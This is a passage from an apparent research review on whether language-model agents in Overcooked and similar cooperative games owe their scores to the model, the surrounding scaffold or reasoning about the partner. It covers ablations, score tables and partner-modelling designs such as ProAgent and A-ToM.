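| Conventions | Worked examples in the prompt | The prompt describes some as already agreed | Develop during training |

The list of tasks may be what helps language-model agents most. A trained agent chooses one of six moves at every step, or 400 times per game, and most sequences of moves achieve nothing. If a language-model agent starts a new task every eight steps, it makes only about 50 choices, and nearly every option is useful kitchen work. In the Burrito-AI tests by Goel and colleagues, trained agents also chose from a list of tasks, and a trained agent led in seven of the nine comparisons with language-model agents.

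Zhang and colleagues, who built ProAgent, credit its random moves with breaking deadlocks. These moves are the clearest case of code producing what looks like coordination, although they involve no reasoning about the partner. The researchers also accept that the controller affects the score, and expect a better controller to improve it.

The trained agents have an unfair advantage too, because most of them practised for millions of steps in the test kitchen, where the language models had never played. Testing ProAgent against FCP is still a reasonable way to find out which complete agent plays better. The scaffold is a problem when researchers credit the result to the language model's understanding of its partner.

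### Changing the model, the prompt and the scaffold

Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of ProAgent in Cramped Room. The versions differed in what the language model wrote before its player acted:

| What the model writes | Score |
|---|---|
| Analysis, guess at the partner's intention, and skill | 204 |
| Analysis and skill | 184 |
| Skill only | 100 |

The researchers describe no other difference between the versions, so the gap of 104 points, or about five soups, seems to come from the model's written reasoning. Poorer choices halved the score even with the same path-finder, which is evidence against the idea that the score depends almost entirely on the code.

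Most of the gain comes from the analysis, which adds 84 points. Guessing the partner's intention adds 20 points, or one soup. The paper gives no error estimates for these three scores, so the smaller gain could be due to chance.

Another experiment supports the objection. When Zhang and colleagues removed the Verificator, which checks whether a chosen skill is possible, ProAgent's success rate over 100 steps fell to 20%. They do not define success or give the full agent's rate in their discussion, so it is unclear how far the rate fell. But GPT-3.5 evidently chose many skills that it could not carry out, and needed the Verificator's feedback to recover. The language model itself writes part of that feedback, the explanation of each failure.

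Newer models may need less checking. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B without a verification step in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* because they consider the best current models reliable enough for most planning tasks. But in the CausalPlan tests, a Llama model of the same size often chose impossible actions in Cramped Room, so reliability probably also depends on the prompt and the list of actions.

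Experiments that change only the language model give stronger evidence that the model matters. Agashe and colleagues ran four models in the same scaffold, with the same computed distances, lists of legal actions and path-finder. Averaged over the five kitchens, pairs of agents using the same model scored 48 with GPT-3.5-turbo, 101 with Mixtral, 135 with GPT-4o and 183 with GPT-4-turbo. If the scores depended mostly on the code, they would be much closer together.

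Changing the scaffold can matter as much. GPT-3.5 was the weakest model in the LLM-Coordination tests, but an earlier version of it produced ProAgent's leading scores. The table gives ProAgent's average over both positions:

| Layout | GPT-3.5 in ProAgent, with trained partners | GPT-3.5 in the LLM-Coordination scaffold, matched pair |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 196 | 33 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 229 | 47 |
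| Coordination Ring | 179 | 40 |
| Forced Coordination | 40 | 67 |
| Counter Circuit | 127 | 53 |

Some of the difference comes from the partners, since a good trained agent can make soup while GPT-3.5 does very little. But GPT-3.5 must have contributed a lot to ProAgent's 127 points in Counter Circuit, because teams of two different trained agents averaged only about 50 points on that layout in the CausalPlan study, which used the same saved networks.

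ProAgent's prompt contains worked examples and its scaffold explains failed choices, whereas the LLM-Coordination prompt contains no examples. Either the examples or the explanations could be why GPT-3.5 did better in ProAgent. It is hard to split the credit between the model and the code into fixed shares, because a strong model scored well in the scaffold where GPT-3.5 failed, and GPT-3.5 scored well in a scaffold that gave it more guidance.

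### Small models that fail even with a good menu

In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (August 2026), Mao and Perrault tested the language model and the code around it separately. All four of their models, which had about 2 to 4 billion parameters, scored zero in Overcooked when they chose one move at a time without further training. One of them, Qwen3-4B, chose to move east 58.8% of the time.

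The researchers then built a menu of whole tasks, much like those in the other scaffolds. At each decision, code finds the currently possible tasks and lists them under shuffled letters. The prompt also includes each player's distance from each pot and which player is closer. The model replies with a letter, and a pathfinder carries out the task.

They also trained the models by reinforcement learning. For each round of training, the pair plays several games, and the algorithm compares each game's score with the average for the group. If R is the score of one game, μ the group's average and σ its standard deviation, every choice in that game receives the advantage

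A = (R − μ) / σ.

Training makes choices from better games more likely. The two players share a fixed model, and each adds its own small set of trainable weights to it, so they can learn different jobs.

The table gives soups per game in Asymmetric Advantages with Qwen3-4B:

| How the model acts | No training on the game | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses single moves | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses tasks from the menu | 0.2 | 6.8 |

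Neither the menu nor the training worked alone. The formula helps explain why training failed with single moves. If every game in a group scores zero, every reward R equals the group mean μ, and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. The menu makes deliveries likely enough for training to begin.

Without training, the small language model choosing from the menu made one soup in every five games. This counts against the simplest form of the objection, because a good task list and a path-finder were not enough on their own to play the game. It also counts against the idea that language models this small have enough common sense to cook soup. Matched pairs of GPT-4-turbo, a far larger model, made 13 soups per game in this kitchen without training.

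Both the tasks and the filter that removes impossible choices matter. When the model had to write the task and its target in a structured format without the filter, training again ended at zero soups. These comparisons use one training run per version, but Mao and Perrault repeated the full method with four models and five runs each, and it averaged between 6.2 and 7.3 soups.

While building the menu, Mao and Perrault also compared a language model with random choice. They needed records of which tasks fail in which situations, so they had a program choose tasks at random in 4,000 practice games. When they tried an untrained language model instead, it kept repeating a narrow set of choices and never reached the stages of fetching a dish, filling it and delivering soup. Its records yielded two useful rules for the filter, compared with 36 from random play. Random play is useful for exploring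 even if it scores badly, and they do not report its score. But a language model that never reaches the last stages of the recipe contributes little to the agent.

A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, helped build the scaffold by reading the game's source code and writing the list of tasks. Fixed algorithms then worked out the filter from the practice records. The code around the language model can therefore be partly the work of another language model, as in Co-π-tree, where GPT-4o writes the rules for playing.

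### The missing control: a planner without a language model

One could test the objection directly by keeping ProAgent's scaffold and replacing the language model with a few fixed rules. A player holding soup would deliver it, a player holding a dish would fill it when it could, and a player holding an onion would put it in a pot. A player with empty hands would fetch an onion if any pot had room and a dish otherwise. The program would use the same path-finder and random moves and play with the same partners. If it scored about as well as ProAgent, the language model would be adding little.

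Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Agashe and colleagues report a test in Overcooked of how much the language model adds to the code around it. Such a test matters because Carroll and colleagues found in 2019 that pairs of planning programs with no language model beat pairs of trained agents. But both planners followed the same plan, so the result doesn't show how a planner would do with an unfamiliar partner. Co-π-tree also plays by fixed rules, and it did about as well as ProAgent when supplying its partner in Forced Coordination. But its rules came from a language model, so this result shows only that the model isn't needed during the game.

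The closest published test is by Mu and colleagues, who compared language-model agents with a scripted planner called Greedy, which comes with the Overcooked-AI software, and with a PBT agent. Their language-model agents differ in how deeply they reason about the partner:

- An order-0 agent chooses its action from the current state and treats the partner as part of the surroundings.
- An order-1 agent predicts what an order-0 partner would do, then chooses the action that fits best with it.
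- An order-2 agent assumes that its partner is an order-1 agent, and therefore that the partner is making a prediction about an order-0 agent.

For an agent of order 1 or 2, the choice in state s is

the action a that maximises Q(s, â, a),

where â is the partner's predicted action and Q is the expected value of the two actions together. The agents don't calculate Q. The language model makes the prediction, and a second prompt includes it when the model chooses an action.

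Mu and colleagues' design, A-ToM (adaptive theory of mind), makes all three orders of prediction and checks which ones match what the partner does. One version follows the order with the fewest mistakes so far. The other chooses an order at random, with weights that start at 1 and are divided by e (about 2.7) after each mistake. If only the order-1 prediction is wrong on the first check, the weights become 1, 0.37 and 1, so the agent then follows the order-1 prediction 16% of the time and each of the others 42% of the time.

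The kitchen was a symmetrical version of Cramped Room with one pot. The researchers measured how many steps a team needed to complete the task, which seems to be a single soup, and counted failures as 100 steps. Lower numbers are better:

| Agent | Average steps with other agents |
|---|---|
| Order 0 | 64.6 |
| Order 1 | 56.0 |
| Order 2 | 60.4 |
| Greedy planner | 54.1 |
| PBT | 49.1 |
| A-ToM, two versions | 48.1 and 49.2 |

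The scripted planner finished sooner on average than all three language-model agents with a fixed order. Its lead over the order-1 agent was only two steps, which is small compared with the stated spreads of about 20 steps. A-ToM, a 70-billion-parameter language model with a method for reading its partner, finished five or six steps sooner than the planner. It did about as well as PBT, a training method that researchers were already using in this game in 2019.

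This supports the objection but does not settle it. The kitchen is small, the task is short, and the published table gives one average per agent without listing the partners it covers. The agents also don't share a scaffold. In the example Mu and colleagues describe, the language model chooses between moving one square west and staying put, so it seems to have less help with movement than ProAgent. The Greedy planner has route planning built in, and a language model with the same route planning might do better than the planner.

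Agashe and colleagues compared GPT-4-turbo with a greedy scripted program in two other games, and GPT-4-turbo did better in both. In Collab Capture, two players chase a thief through rooms with doors. GPT-4-turbo succeeded in every game and the greedy program in half. In Collab Escape, two players repair two generators and reach an exit while a killer hunts them. GPT-4-turbo succeeded in 83% of games and the greedy program in none. A player in Collab Escape may have to lure the killer away from its partner, which a program that only heads for its own goal would never do. The number of games was small (apparently 12 and 6), and one extra rule might have been enough to make a scripted program lure the killer away.

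### Planning the work or understanding the partner

The published results mainly show that language models can plan kitchen tasks. There is less evidence that they understand their partners, and much of that evidence comes from games other than standard Overcooked.

Prompted agents exceed trained partners' usual scores by the most in Asymmetric Advantages, where one player can make soup alone. When Mao and Perrault's trained language models played together in that kitchen, one player spent about 69% of its choices on loading onions and also covered the later stages, while the other waited 72% of the time. Neither used a counter to pass anything. When each played alone, one delivered four soups and the other two, so both had learned every step of making and delivering soup.

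In Forced Coordination, Mao and Perrault's trained pair averaged 7.6 soups, but neither player could deliver any without the other. A high score on that layout therefore shows cooperation, while in Asymmetric Advantages it may show only that one player is competent. The two players had trained together, so even their cooperation in Forced Coordination may rely on conventions that a new partner wouldn't know. Nobody has published the same comparison, with and without a partner, for ProAgent.

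#### What the questions measure

CoordinationQA, a question set by Agashe and colleagues, is meant to test planning separately from understanding. GPT-4-turbo scored over 80% on the questions about the environment, but these can be fairly easy. In one published example, the model is told that a pot has "3 out of 3 onions" and must say how many more it needs. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o also did well on the partner questions, which in Overcooked are about what the partner intends to do next.

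Yet no model reached 40% on the questions about the best next action, and some open models did worse than random guessing. So a model can often predict its partner's action and still not find the best action to take in response. This resembles the belief-action gap in the Burrito-AI tests, where agents were right about their partner's task but chose a task for themselves that didn't fit with it.

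GPT-4-turbo can score 160 in Counter Circuit despite its wrong answers on the test, partly because the questions cover only difficult moments. Each question also has only one correct answer, so all mistakes count equally on the test, although some matter less than others in a game. For example, putting an onion on the second-best square of a counter may add only a step or two.

Overcooked scores correlated more strongly with performance on the environment questions than on the partner questions. This is consistent with success in Overcooked depending mostly on understanding the kitchen, but four models are weak evidence, and a generally stronger model will tend to do better on everything.

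#### Hanabi, where the partner matters more

In the card game Hanabi, matched pairs of trained agents average about 24 points, while GPT-4-turbo averages 13.3, GPT-4o 8.3, GPT-3.5-turbo 1.3 and Mixtral 0.3. The scaffold helps the language models much less here than in Overcooked. It lists the legal moves and works out which card each pile needs next, because the models often miscounted, but they must interpret hints themselves, which a path-finder can't do for them.

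The contrast fits the suggestion that prompted agents do well in Overcooked partly because the game rarely requires them to work out what their partner believes. It doesn't show that trained agents understand beliefs better, because pairs that trained together can use conventions that other partners don't know. The self-play agent lost more than half its score with unfamiliar partners, while GPT-4-turbo's score barely changed.

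Agashe and colleagues also removed parts of the Hanabi agent. Without a separate step in which the model interpreted its partner's last action, the score fell from 13.3 to 10.3. When they also removed a second prompt to check each move for fatal mistakes, the score fell to 4.3, and the pair lost all its lives in every game. In Collab Escape, the step for interpreting the partner's action raised the success rate from 50% to 83%, a difference of only two games out of six.

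#### When thinking about the partner makes things worse

Mu and colleagues found that predicting a partner's actions can help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what the partner assumes. In their Overcooked kitchen, two order-0 agents failed in all 30 games. In the researchers' example, both agents head for the square beside the pot without allowing for each other, and the game blocks them. Two order-1 agents did little better, averaging 96 steps, because each can give way, expecting the other to go first. An order-0 agent paired with an order-1 agent needed 44 steps, because the order-1 agent yields while the order-0 agent advances.

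The same thing happens in a simple game that the researchers also used, in which both players choose A or B and score 5 points if their choices differ. Over 15 rounds, pairs with matching assumptions scored the maximum of 75, while badly matched pairs averaged between 0 and 22. Two players choosing at random would average 37.5, more than any of the badly matched pairs.

These tests show that predicting a partner helps. But the agent needs to predict only the next move, which is a very limited kind of understanding, and the main benefit is that the players stop doing the same thing at the same time. ProAgent's random moves can also achieve that. Mu and colleagues do not compare A-ToM with an agent that sometimes steps aside at random, so it is unknown how much of A-ToM's advantage comes from predicting its partner.

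#### Starting and answering requests for help

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder version of the game, built on Overcooked-AI and ProAgent's code. Two language-model agents, Alice and Bob, work in separate kitchens with a shared counter. Alice can cut and blend ingredients, while Bob can cook, bake and deliver. Only one of them has the recipe, so they have to talk. For example, Bob may ask Alice to fetch an apple and put it on the counter.

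The researchers score each request and each response by whether it moves the task forward. They compare an agent's actions with a correct sequence using

TES = (1 + β²)D / (m + β²n),

where m is the length of the correct sequence, n is the number of actions the agent has taken, D is how many steps of the correct sequence it has completed in order, and β is 0.95. If several correct sequences exist, they use the one that gives the highest score.

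Suppose the correct sequence has eight steps and Alice has completed the first five without wasting any actions. Her TES is 0.76. If Bob asks for the correct sixth step, which would raise her TES to 0.85, the request counts as a success. If he asks for something useless, which would lower it to 0.71, the request counts as a failure.

Most models with at least 14 billion parameters were better at answering requests than at making them. Answering mostly requires an agent to follow a clear instruction. To make a useful request, an agent has to track the recipe, notice what it can't do itself and work out how its partner could help. The second skill is closer to what standard Overcooked requires, because its players can't talk.

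The tasks have six levels, and higher levels need more joint actions. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed within one and a half times the shortest possible time:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 86 | 68 | 34 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88 | 76 | 56 | 22 | 4 | 6 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 70 | 42 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

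Ten human participants were nearly perfect at every level. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may get further before they fail. In the version published in November 2025, Sun and colleagues extended the tests to 13 models and still found significant weaknesses in starting collaboration and in adapting during a task.

The models' main difficulty was probably keeping track of where they were in a long plan, rather than understanding what a partner could do. Four models handled the first joint action in a task well but did worse on each later one. When the researchers rewrote the recipe so that every step matched a single action, the models' results improved, but the decline remained. When the researchers moved a later joint action to the start of the task, GPT-4o and Llama3.1-70B did much better at it, and the decline largely disappeared.

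People may value mutual understanding with an agent even when it doesn't improve the score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had people work with a language-model agent on a shared task in real time. Letting the agent reason about the person's thinking made no significant difference to team performance, but participants understood the agent better and felt that it understood them. Two-way conversation lowered team performance, and most participants thought that talking to the agent added to their work.
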